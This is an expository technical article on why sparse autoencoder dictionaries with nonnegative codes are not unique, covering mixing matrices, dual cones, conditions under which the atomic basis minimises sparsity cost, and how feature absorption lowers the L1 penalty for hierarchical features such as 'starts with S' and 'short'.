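# Co-occurring features and the non-uniqueness of nonnegative sparse codes

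## Sparse autoencoders, nonnegative codes and what a unique basis would mean

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction will match something a person can name, such as French text or a word that begins with S. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. More than one list of directions can reproduce the same activity, which is an old problem for methods that split data into parts. When two properties of the text tend to occur together, some of the possible lists contain a direction that stands for both.

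### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, this vector has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes that features, which are properties of the input, correspond to directions in activation space. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis in this form and also surveys cases that fit it badly. In some models, for instance, the days of the week seem to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and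 no single direction can represent a circle. The ambiguity discussed here arises even where the hypothesis holds exactly.

A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. It can do so if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues describe the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. We can read the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second, and this is correct whenever at most one of them is present. When both are present they cancel, so h is 0 and both appear to be absent. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, this happens on only 0.25% of them. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with few errors, provided they seldom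 occur together.

Superposition is the reason for using a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions. Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, which would be too few to give each feature its own.

### The autoencoder and its sparsity devices

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector (a bias), and applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

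z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of z is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent, and the whole vector z is the code for that input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the code:

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

Column i of the matrix D is the decoder direction of latent i, the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction. D is called the dictionary, and it usually has several times as many columns as the activation vector has dimensions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a dictionary of 4,096 directions for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M and let 40 latents be active at a time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. A latent is part of the autoencoder, while a feature is something the network represents, and a latent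 may or may not match a feature.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small across many activations. Minimizing this error does not require the code to be sparse, so training also needs a way to keep most latents at zero, and three methods are common.

The L1 penalty adds to the loss the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a weight λ that sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves this penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the loss can fall without the codes becoming sparser. One way to prevent this is to fix all decoder directions at length 1. Another, described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), is to weight each activation by the length of its direction, so that the penalty uses the sum of z_i‖d_i‖ over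 all latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two methods have the same optimal solutions up to scale. From here on, "L1 cost" means the length-weighted sum.

Neither repair removes a second defect. The L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose an input consists of an amount a of one unit-length direction, and let z be the activation for that direction. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz. If a exceeds λ/2, the loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder gets the direction right but underestimates the amount.

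An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, regardless of the size of its activation. This is closer to what most people mean by sparse, but gradient descent can't optimize the count directly because small changes to a parameter generally leave it the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed this with JumpReLU, a function that leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. They trained the threshold using an approximate gradient.

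A TopK autoencoder trains on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets all others to zero, so whoever trains it chooses the L0 count in advance. Nelson and colleagues call TopK the most popular choice at present. A TopK latent could be negative if fewer than k candidates were positive. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to prevent this and report that the ReLU makes no visible difference to training.

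In their usual forms, all three kinds of autoencoder produce codes with no negative entries. Nelson and colleagues think this is a handicap, because such a dictionary needs two latents to cover a direction and its opposite, and their variants allow negative codes. The nonnegative kind is still standard and is the subject here.

### The model x = Dz

Subtract the decoder bias from every activation vector, so that it drops out of the notation, and suppose that reconstruction is exact. What is left is

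x = Dz, with z ≥ 0.

If the activation vectors are the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding codes are the columns of a matrix Z, the model becomes X = DZ. The entries of D can be positive or negative because activations can be.

This resembles nonnegative matrix factorization, a much older technique in which both factors must be nonnegative. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it by factoring 13,232 photographs of faces into 49 components, which turn out to be parts of faces. Brightness is never negative, so a component can add to the picture but never cancel what another has added.

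An autoencoder constrains only the signs of its codes, so its decoder directions can cancel one another. A rival dictionary with negative entries is therefore admissible, though it would not be in the face example. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) uses the name semi-nonnegative matrix factorization for problems in which only one factor has to be nonnegative. Uniqueness results that rely on a nonnegative dictionary do not carry over to the version with a signed dictionary, but Fu and colleagues regard this version as a simple extension of the classical problem and note that many other results do.

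The equation is also more permissive than a real autoencoder because it allows z to be any nonnegative vector, whereas a trained encoder has to compute z with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off. Dorrell studies the more permissive problem to learn what the training objective rewards before considering the encoder's limits.

### Two descriptions of the word "short"

The running example comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which studied latents that seem to track the first letter of a word. Feature 1 is "starts with S" and feature 2 is "the word *short*". Their directions, d1 and d2, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. Feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 is active on 5%, always together with feature 1, because "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call such a pair a hierarchy,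 with feature 1 as the parent and feature 2 as the child.

The percentages come from their toy experiment with four features in a 50-dimensional space. They are much higher than they would be in ordinary English, but the argument depends only on the pattern of co-occurrence. Both features are active with probability p11 = 0.05, feature 1 alone with probability p10 = 0.20, and feature 2 alone with probability p01 = 0.

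An autoencoder with two latents faces just three kinds of input, and at least two dictionaries reproduce all of them:

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation vector | Code if the directions are d1 and d2 | Code if the directions are d1 and d1 + d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start with S | 75% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Starts with S, is not "short" | 20% | d1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | 5% | d1 + d2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

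The dictionary with directions d1 and d2 is the atomic basis, in which every feature has its own latent. It represents "short" with two active latents. The other dictionary has a latent for the sum of d1 and d2 and represents "short" with that latent alone, while the "starts with S" latent stays at zero. Both dictionaries give perfect reconstructions with nonnegative codes, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. Chanin and colleagues call the second outcome absorption, because the child's latent now includes the parent's direction. A composed latent is one whose direction is a sum of feature directions and which fires when those features occur together.

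### Uniqueness up to order and scale

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. The numbering of the latents is arbitrary, and so is the length of a decoder direction, since doubling the direction and halving the activations leaves everything else as it was. A useful definition of uniqueness has to ignore both. Call the factorization X = DZ unique if every other admissible pair (D′, Z′) with the same product has the form

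D′ = DPS and Z′ = S⁻¹PᵀZ,

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the latents, and S is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which rescales them. Fu and colleagues define identifiability in the same way. Definitions for signed codes usually allow a change of sign as well, but a nonnegative code would turn negative if its sign changed, so that freedom disappears. The two dictionaries in the table fail the test, because no reordering or rescaling turns d2 into d1 + d2.

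The definition covers the codes as well as the directions, and a wide dictionary can allow more than one code for the same x. For example, three unit directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, add up to zero, so raising all three activations by the same amount leaves x unchanged. Nelson and colleagues prove a related theorem that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy and still activate different latents on the same inputs. The example of "short" is simpler because the directions within each of its two dictionaries are linearly independent. Each dictionary therefore determines the code, and the only ambiguity is in the choice of dictionary.

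Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can determine the factors uniquely under one criterion but not under another. Exact reconstruction with nonnegative codes is a fairly weak criterion. Also requiring the lowest L0 or L1 penalty is stronger and may leave only one solution, but that solution is not guaranteed to be the atomic basis. A rule that prefers the fewest active latents would choose the second dictionary in the table.

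The word "identifiable" often covers two separate questions. Dorrell and colleagues ask whether a method recovers the true factors, assuming the data came from a particular dictionary and set of codes. That question suits a toy model, but nobody has the true list of factors for a trained language model. Nelson and colleagues ask whether two autoencoders trained separately on the same activations learn nearly the same directions and codes, which can be measured. If they don't, at least one of them has failed to find the network's own features. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both autoencoders could have learned d1 + d2.

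The choice of dictionary matters in practice to someone who watches a single latent to detect when a model is handling a certain kind of content. Under the second dictionary, the latent with direction d1 looks like a good detector for words that start with S, because every word that activates it does start with S. But it stays at zero on "short", so it misses 5 of every 25 inputs it should catch. Chanin and colleagues worry about this most when the latent is supposed to track bias or deception, because a monitor with unexplained gaps is much less useful there.

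Steering has the same problem. Steering a model means adding a decoder direction to its activations, or subtracting one, to change what it does next. Adding d2 strengthens only "short", while adding d1 + d2 also strengthens "starts with S". Under the second dictionary, the d1 latent is already zero on the word "short", so switching it off to erase the first letter has no effect on that word.

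## How nonnegative codes can be mixed without changing the reconstruction

The two dictionaries for "short", with directions (d1, d2) and (d1, d1 + d2), belong to a much larger family of dictionaries that reconstruct the same data. The family can be derived in one line of matrix algebra. Requiring nonnegative codes shrinks it by an amount that depends on which features occur together.

### The mixing matrix

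Take a dictionary D with n latents and its codes Z. Choose any n × n matrix M that has an inverse, replace the codes by MZ, and replace the dictionary by DM⁻¹. The reconstruction stays the same:

(DM⁻¹)(MZ) = D(M⁻¹M)Z = DZ.

Each row of the mixing matrix M contains the coefficients that combine the old codes into one new code, and each column of M⁻¹ contains the coefficients that combine the old directions into one new direction. In the example of "short", M has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the new codes are z1 − z2 and z2. The columns of M⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the new directions are d1 and d1 + d2.

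Fu and colleagues begin their discussion of uniqueness with the identity DZ = (DM⁻¹)(MZ), because without constraints on the factors every invertible M yields another solution. Decoder directions in an autoencoder may have entries of either sign, so DM⁻¹ is always an acceptable dictionary, and the new solution is valid as long as MZ has no negative entries.

Mixing produces every rival dictionary with n latents if the directions in D are linearly independent and no entry of the code z is a fixed linear combination of the other entries. The activation vectors then span an n-dimensional space. A rival with n latents must span the same space, so its directions are linear combinations of the old ones, and D′ = DM⁻¹ for some M. Since the directions in D′ are also linearly independent, each x has only one code under D′, which is Mz.

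The standard encoder can compute all of these mixed codes. When the directions are linearly independent, the matrix D⁺ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ recovers the code from the activation vector, since D⁺D is the identity and D⁺x = z. An encoder with weights MD⁺ therefore outputs Mz, and the ReLU does not change it if Mz has no negative entries. For "short", the first latent of the mixed dictionary computes (d1 − d2)·x, which is 1 when the activation vector is d1 and 0 when it is d1 + d2. The gap in that latent's coverage does not reduce the encoder's accuracy.

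### The data cone and its dual

The condition MZ ≥ 0 applies to each row of M separately. A row m satisfies it if m·z ≥ 0 for every code z in the data. The inequality then also holds for every nonnegative combination of these codes. The set of all such combinations is the data cone, and the vectors m that satisfy the inequality on this cone form its dual cone. An invertible matrix M is therefore admissible exactly when all its rows lie in the dual cone.

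BahooToroody and Abaei (2026), in *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records*, prove a version of this result for machine maintenance. In their model, x holds a machine's sensor readings, such as temperatures and pressures on a ship. Each column of the dictionary is the pattern of readings that one fault, such as a clogged filter, produces, and z holds each fault's severity. Severity can't be negative, but a fault can raise or lower a reading, so the dictionary is signed. If nobody knows which fault caused which readings, the dictionaries that fit the record are exactly those obtained from mixing matrices whose rows lie in the dual cone.

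With two features, we can plot the codes in a plane, with z1 on the horizontal axis and z2 on the vertical axis. All codes lie in the upper right quadrant, and the data cone is the narrowest wedge from the origin that contains them. A row m of the mixing matrix produces only nonnegative values if it makes an angle of at most 90° with every code. If the wedge runs from angle a to angle b, the dual cone, which is the set of all such rows, therefore runs from b − 90° to a + 90°. A narrow wedge has a wide dual cone, so data in which the features occur in nearly fixed proportions allow many mixings.

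If each feature occurs alone at least once, the wedge fills the quadrant from 0° to 90°. The dual is the same quadrant, so M cannot have a negative entry. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) uses the standard term "separable" for codes whose cone fills the whole nonnegative region. In the example of "short", the nonzero codes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), at 0° and 45°. The dual runs from −45° to 90°, and the row (1, −1) lies on its lower edge. A row of (1, −1.1) would fall outside the dual because it would give "short" a code entry of −0.1.

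In activation space, the same constraint means that every activation vector must lie inside the cone whose edges are the decoder directions, because codes are nonnegative. If d1 points right and d2 points up, the data lie along two rays, one at 0° for other words that start with S and one at 45° for "short". The atomic basis encloses them in a wedge from 0° to 90°, while the dictionary with d1 + d2 encloses them in the tightest possible wedge, from 0° to 45°. If the first direction stays at 0°, the second can point anywhere from 45° to just short of 180°, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

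### Adding codes and subtracting codes

Moving the second direction away from the first corresponds to adding codes. Pick any β > 0 and use

z1′ = z1 + βz2 with direction d1, and z2′ = z2 with direction d2 − βd1.

For any data, the extra βd1 in the first term cancels the missing βd1 in the second, so the sum is still z1d1 + z2d2, and both new codes are nonnegative because they are sums of nonnegative numbers.

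Nonnegativity alone therefore never uniquely determines a model with a signed dictionary and at least two latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 16.8 million ordered pairs, and each pair can mix this way with its own value of β.

Subtracting codes moves the second direction toward the first. For δ > 0, use

z1′ = z1 − δz2 with direction d1, and z2′ = z2 with direction d2 + δd1.

The reconstruction is again unchanged, but z1 − δz2 must stay nonnegative on every input. The largest possible δ is therefore the smallest ratio z1/z2 among the inputs where feature 2 is active. If feature 2 is active without feature 1 on even one input, that smallest ratio is zero and no subtraction is possible. For "short" the ratio is always 1, so δ can be anything up to 1, and δ = 1 gives the direction d1 + d2. If "starts with S" had only half the strength of "short" on one input, the limit would be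 ½.

BahooToroody and Abaei describe adding and subtracting codes with a single parameter, t. They write the second direction as d2 − td1 and show that t can take any value from minus the smallest ratio upward. Positive values of t add codes and negative values subtract them, so the data limit only subtraction.

The two operations are inverses, so their names depend on the starting dictionary. If we start from the directions d1 and d1 + d2, adding codes with β = 1 gives the atomic basis for "short".

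Adding codes can also leave the number of active latents unchanged. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) points this out for a parent feature that is active whenever its child is. Adding some of the child's code to the parent's only strengthens a parent latent that was already active. With β = 1, the code for "short" changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which still has two active latents, so an L0 penalty cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. The problem of subtracting some of the child's code from the parent's does not arise in the paper's model, because a child can be far stronger than its parent and the ratio z1/z2 therefore has no positive lower limit.

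For a model with n latents, M has n² entries. BahooToroody and Abaei prove that nonnegativity restricts the ranges of the free parameters but does not reduce their number. With three faults there are nine parameters, three of which are harmless changes of scale. An engineer can remove the other six by introducing one fault at a time, confirming that the others are absent, and recording the readings. Each experiment removes two parameters, so three experiments leave only the scales.

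This depends on the engineer knowing that the other faults are absent. Suppose an input contains only feature 2, so its code in the atomic basis is (0, 1). Adding codes changes this to (β, 1), which looks like the code of an input with two features. The input is in the data, but its activation vector doesn't show that it contains only one feature. An autoencoder trains without labels for this, so something else would have to steer it away from the second description.

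### When the dictionary must be nonnegative too

Chemists have studied this ambiguity since 1971, when Lawton and Sylvestre analyzed spectra of mixtures of two unknown substances. Each measured spectrum is a sum of the pure spectra, weighted by concentration. Concentrations and absorptions cannot be negative, but even with both constraints, a range of pure spectra can usually fit the measurements. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity, although M need not be a rotation.

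*Handling experimental data in FACPACK*, by Sawall, Kubis and colleagues, describes the possible solutions for three substances as triangles in a plane. Each triangle must contain an inner polygon, which keeps the concentrations nonnegative, and fit within an outer polygon, which keeps the spectra nonnegative. A sparse autoencoder has no outer polygon, because its directions can have negative entries. The triangle can therefore always grow, which amounts to adding codes together.

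The strict version of these tests is fragile. Sawall and colleagues analyzed low-noise infrared spectra from a rhodium-catalyzed reaction and found that no factorization satisfied both sign constraints exactly. They had to allow negative entries of up to about 1.2% of the maximum in the concentrations and 0.1% in the spectra. The limit on δ is similarly fragile because it depends on the single input with the smallest ratio. That input sets the limit only if the autoencoder has to reconstruct it perfectly.

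Ordinary nonnegative matrix factorization requires both the codes and the directions to be nonnegative, as in the chemists' problem. Adding codes then works only while d2 − βd1 has no negative entry. If d1 is positive in some coordinate where d2 is zero, every positive β fails. Similarly, subtraction fails for every positive δ if even one input has feature 2 alone. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) shows that a factorization with two components is unique if and only if each direction has a positive entry where the other has a zero, and each code is positive on some input where the other is zero. With more components, this condition is still necessary for uniqueness but not sufficient.

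Requiring the dictionary to be nonnegative would not solve the problem of "short". Let d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0, 1). Adding β times the second code to the first requires replacing d2 with d2 − βd1, which has a negative first entry and so isn't allowed. But d1 + d2 = (1, 1) is allowed, and the codes permit subtracting the second code from the first, so the absorbed dictionary would still fit.

Because an autoencoder's dictionary can have negative entries, exact reconstruction alone doesn't rule out adding one latent's code to another's, so a further criterion is needed. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) fixes the total activation of each latent over the data and chooses the dictionary whose directions enclose the smallest volume. The paper proves that this recovers the true factors if the codes are sufficiently scattered, which is a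 weaker condition than having every feature occur alone.

The codes for "short" do not meet the condition. Multiplying each direction by its latent's average activation puts all latents on the same scale. The atomic basis then becomes 0.25d1 and 0.05d2, which span a parallelogram of area 0.0125. The mixed dictionary becomes 0.20d1 and 0.05(d1 + d2), with area 0.0100. The volume criterion would therefore select the mixed dictionary, even though the criterion removes the ambiguity that comes from adding codes.

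Dorrell and colleagues instead penalize the squares of the activations and weights. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for recovery that involves the angles between the feature directions. In one of their simulations, the network separated the features when their directions were perpendicular and mixed them when the directions partly opposed each other. In another, the network separated features whose directions were partly aligned, though it would have mixed them had the directions been perpendicular. The L1 and L0 costs behave more simply, at least in the favourable case proved below.

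### More latents than dimensions

The mixing identity still holds when a dictionary has more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, even though its directions cannot be linearly independent. The identity requires an inverse of M, an n × n matrix with one row per latent, but not of D. In a dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, we can mix two latents in the same way as before without changing the other 4,094.

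Mixing no longer accounts for all the alternative codes, because one x can have several codes under the same dictionary, as with the three directions at 120 degrees to one another. The choice among them can differ from one input to the next, whereas a mixing matrix applies the same transformation to every input.

Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) also show, in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, that two dictionaries that give the same reconstruction can span different spaces when the data have fewer independent dimensions than the dictionary has components. This condition always holds for a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. One of their examples can easily be adapted to text. Suppose every input has exactly one of three languages and one of three topics, and every activation vector contains the same constant vector c. A dictionary could include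 c in all three language directions, in all three topic directions, or split it between the two groups in any proportion. The codes would be identical in each case, and only the directions would differ. A decoder bias could also include c.

Codes with at most k active latents are unique if the dictionary D meets a condition that Peng and colleagues require: ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two such codes gave the same x, their difference v would have at most 2k nonzero entries and satisfy Dv = 0. The condition would then force v to be zero, so the codes would be the same. A large dictionary has too many combinations of latents to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues check a similar condition only for the combinations that appear in the data.

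Neither condition prevents mixing, because mixing changes the dictionary along with the codes. If the inequality holds for D, it still holds after replacing d2 with d2 − βd1 for small β, with a slightly smaller γ. For a parent and child, adding the codes does not increase the number of active latents.

The encoder may be a bigger obstacle to mixing. When there are more latents than dimensions, no fixed matrix recovers every possible code from x, and a sparse code depends on the ReLU to set most latents to zero. A single latent therefore cannot always reproduce the mixed code z1 + βz2, which is a sum of two ReLU outputs. So a trained autoencoder may allow fewer mixings than the algebra does.

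### A case in which the atomic basis has the lowest cost

There is a simple setting where sparsity does select the atomic basis. The following assumptions serve as the baseline:

- The features have n linearly independent directions d1, …, dn, and every activation vector is exactly Dz with z ≥ 0.
- The autoencoder has n latents, as many as there are features, and reconstructs every input exactly with nonnegative codes.
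- Each feature is active alone on some share of the inputs, however small.

Under these assumptions, the atomic basis uniquely minimizes both the expected L1 cost and the expected L0 cost, up to order and scale.

Let D′ be any rival dictionary that satisfies the second assumption. The inputs with a single feature have activation vectors along d1, …, dn, so the data span n dimensions. The rival is therefore a mixing, by the earlier argument, with D = D′M and codes z′ = Mz.

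When only feature i is active, with strength a > 0, the rival code is a times column i of M. Codes are nonnegative, so column i has no negative entries. The same argument applies to every feature, so all of M is nonnegative. Because each feature can occur alone, the data cone is as wide as possible and its dual cone contains only nonnegative vectors, so M cannot subtract one feature's activation from another's.

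For the L1 cost, write Mji for the entry of M in row j and column i. The equation D = D′M expresses each feature direction as a nonnegative sum of rival directions, di = Σj Mji d′j. The triangle inequality then gives

‖di‖ ≤ Σj Mji ‖d′j‖.

The L1 penalty for a code z under the rival dictionary is Σj z′j‖d′j‖. Substituting z′ = Mz gives Σi zi (Σj Mji‖d′j‖), which is at least Σi zi‖di‖, the penalty in the atomic basis. So the atomic basis has an equal or smaller L1 penalty on every input.

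The expected costs are equal only if the triangle inequality is an equality for every feature, since every feature is active on some inputs. Equality for feature i requires all the rival directions used to build d_i to point the same way. The rival directions are linearly independent, so no two of them point the same way, and each d_i is built from only one. Each column of M therefore has exactly one positive entry. Because M is invertible, these entries lie in different rows, so M only reorders and rescales the latents.

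The L0 cost requires a counting argument instead. Suppose s features are active on an input. All the numbers are nonnegative, so nothing can cancel, and a rival latent is active if its row of M has a positive entry in any of the s corresponding columns. These columns are linearly independent, so they have nonzero entries in at least s different rows, which means at least s rival latents are active. When only feature i is active, the number of active rival latents equals the number of positive entries in column i. If the expected L0 costs are equal, that number must be one for every i, and M again only reorders and rescales.

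To see the size of the effect, let feature 1 be "French text" and feature 2 be "text about cooking", with perpendicular unit directions and strength 1. Suppose 20% of inputs are French only, 5% are about cooking only, 5% are both, and 70% are neither.

| Directions | French only | Cooking only | Both | Expected L0 cost | Expected L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
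| d1, d2 − d1 (codes added, β = 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| d1, d1 + d2 (codes subtracted, δ = 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | inadmissible | inadmissible |

Mixing with any positive β raises the expected L0 penalty by the full p01 = 0.05, because each input about cooking alone now has two active latents. The expected L1 penalty rises gradually with β, by (p11 + p01)(β + ‖d2 − βd1‖ − 1). For small β this increase is close to 0.10β(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between d1 and d2. The atomic basis has the lowest L1 penalty at any angle, but the difference is very small when the directions are nearly parallel. If cos θ is 0.9, the increase for a small mixture is about a tenth of the increase for perpendicular directions.

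The proof treats the decoder bias as fixed, which matters for features that are usually on. A feature with strength 1 that is active on 90% of inputs has an expected L1 penalty of 0.9. If training can add the feature's direction d to the bias and give the latent the direction −d, the latent needs to fire only on the other 10% of inputs, which reduces the penalty to 0.1. Dorrell, whose model includes a learned bias, finds a similar condition. Features that each occur alone at least once pass a test that every optimum of the L1 loss must pass, provided their directions are perpendicular or all of them are off together on at least half of the inputs. This result allows reconstruction error, unlike the baseline, but passing the test does not guarantee that the atomic basis is the best solution.

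*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an actual autoencoder loss, including the encoder. If nearly every input has at most one active feature, the true directions are an optimal solution. This is a much stronger assumption than the baseline's, which requires only one input per feature where that feature is active alone. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In 768 dimensions, at most 1,536 directions can satisfy this, too few for the dictionaries now in use.

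The weakest point of the baseline result is its assumptions about the features. The proof requires only that each direction occurs alone in the data, not that d1, …, dn are the network's own features, so it applies equally well to any other set of directions with that property. In the "short" example, the activation vectors that occur are d1 and d1 + d2. If we treat these two directions as the features, all the assumptions hold. The same proof shows that the dictionary with the composed direction is the unique minimum of both costs, and that the atomic basis has a higher cost.

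The next section therefore drops the premise of exclusive activation, using a child feature that never occurs without its parent. The two sections after it restore exclusive activation and drop the other premises. The first gives the autoencoder spare latents, and the second allows reconstruction error or provides fewer latents than features.

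## Absorption: a general feature taken over by a more specific one

Because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the baseline result does not guarantee the atomic basis here. Sparsity instead favours the composed direction d1 + d2, by an amount that depends on how the strengths of the two features vary.

### Hierarchy, absorption and splitting

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy as requiring only that the child never occur without its parent (p01 = 0). Separating the two features also requires that the parent sometimes occur without the child (p10 > 0). Otherwise the two could always appear together in the same proportion, and no method could tell them apart.

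*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the parent is active exactly when at least one of its children is. "Dog" meets this definition if the network has a feature for every breed, but "starts with S" meets it only if every S word has its own feature.

In absorption, the child's latent adds the parent's direction as well as its own, and the parent's latent fires weakly or not at all. In feature splitting, which was observed earlier, several specific latents replace a general one. This often happens when researchers train a wider autoencoder on the same activations. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found one latent for tokens with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens with a capital "L". They consider this split harmless because each latent has a simple description without exceptions, and the two latents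 together cover both cases of the letter.

In the idealized case, feature splitting is absorption in which the specific features account for every occurrence of the general one. Let d0 be the direction for the letter L, and let dU and dL be the directions for upper and lower case. If every L word has one case or the other, the only activation vectors are d0 + dU and d0 + dL. Two latents with these directions reproduce both vectors without a latent for d0 ever firing, so they have absorbed the general feature completely and no general latent is left. "Starts with S" also occurs without "short", so its latent survives but doesn't fire on "short".

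To separate splitting from absorption, Chanin and colleagues train a linear classifier for the letter on a few latents and then add one more. If the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, rises by more than 0.03, they treat the added latent as part of a split. They look for absorption only among words that all the split latents miss.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense, where a general direction such as "fruit" replaces the specific directions for "apple", "banana" and "pear". This loses the difference between an apple and a pear, so it lowers the total loss only when the sparsity penalty is heavy enough to outweigh the added reconstruction error.

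*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the view that a child feature is nested inside its parent. It reports that no absorbing latent in its trained autoencoders lies below its parent latent and that 99.99% are incomparable with it, and concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts. Absorption itself could cause some of this. Once the "starts with S" latent stops activating on "short", the inputs that activate the "short" latent are no longer a subset of those that activate the parent latent, even though the feature "short" is still nested inside the feature "starts with S". Testing whether two features are nested therefore requires evidence other than the parent latent, such as labels.

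### Why the sparsity cost falls

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss by constructing a family of autoencoders. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent takes over:

- Latent 1 has encoder weights d1 − δd2 and decoder direction d1.
- Latent 2 has encoder weights d2 and decoder direction d2 + δd1.

The autoencoders have no biases. With δ = 0 we have the atomic basis, and with δ = 1 we have full absorption.

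On "short", latent 1 outputs (d1 − δd2)·(d1 + d2) = 1 − δ and latent 2 outputs d2·(d1 + d2) = 1, because d1 and d2 are perpendicular unit vectors. On any other word that starts with S, they output 1 and 0 respectively, and on all other inputs both output 0. These are the codes that subtraction produces, so reconstruction is exact for every δ and only the sparsity loss can change with δ.

The activations add up to 2 − δ on "short" and to 1 on other S words, so the expected sparsity loss is

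p11(2 − δ) + p10.

It falls at the constant rate p11 as δ grows, from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 in the running example. If the child ever occurs, gradient descent within this family can always lower the total loss by increasing δ.

Part of this saving comes from a change of scale, because the second decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²) and grows as δ increases. Under the length-weighted L1 cost, "short" costs

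(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Its slope is −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), which is negative for every δ, so the preference for absorption survives.

| δ | Sum of activations | Length-weighted L1 cost | L0 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

About 0.029 of the original 0.050 saving remains. The L1 penalty falls continuously as δ increases to 1, but the L0 penalty falls only when δ reaches 1 and absorption is complete, because both latents fire on "short" until then. The L0 penalty therefore has no gradient that would move training toward full absorption.

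When the two feature directions are perpendicular, √2 is the length of the diagonal from the origin to d1 + d2. Reaching that point in the atomic basis takes one unit step to the right and one up, for a total length of 2, while the composed latent points straight along the diagonal. If the two directions already point nearly the same way, the diagonal is only slightly shorter than the two steps. With a cosine of 0.9 between them, the penalty for "short" falls only from 2 to about 1.95.

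Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only members of one family, so it does not establish that the best possible autoencoder absorbs. For the running example, the baseline proof already covers every other dictionary with two latents, and the triangle inequality extends the result to any number of latents. The L1 norm of a code is the total length of the steps that lead to the reconstruction, so it can't be less than the length of the reconstruction. An exact code for "short" therefore has an L1 norm of at least √2, and an exact code for any other S word has an L1 norm of at least 1. Full absorption attains both minimums, so no dictionary of any size can reconstruct these inputs exactly with a lower L1 norm.

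The conclusion also holds if the autoencoder is allowed some reconstruction error. For an input x with reconstruction x̂, the loss is at least ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖x̂‖. This bound is smallest when x̂ points in the same direction as x and is shorter by λ/2. The absorbed dictionary has a latent in each direction that occurs, so it can reach this minimum on every input. It is therefore a global minimum of the training loss if λ < 2 and the decoder bias stays at zero.

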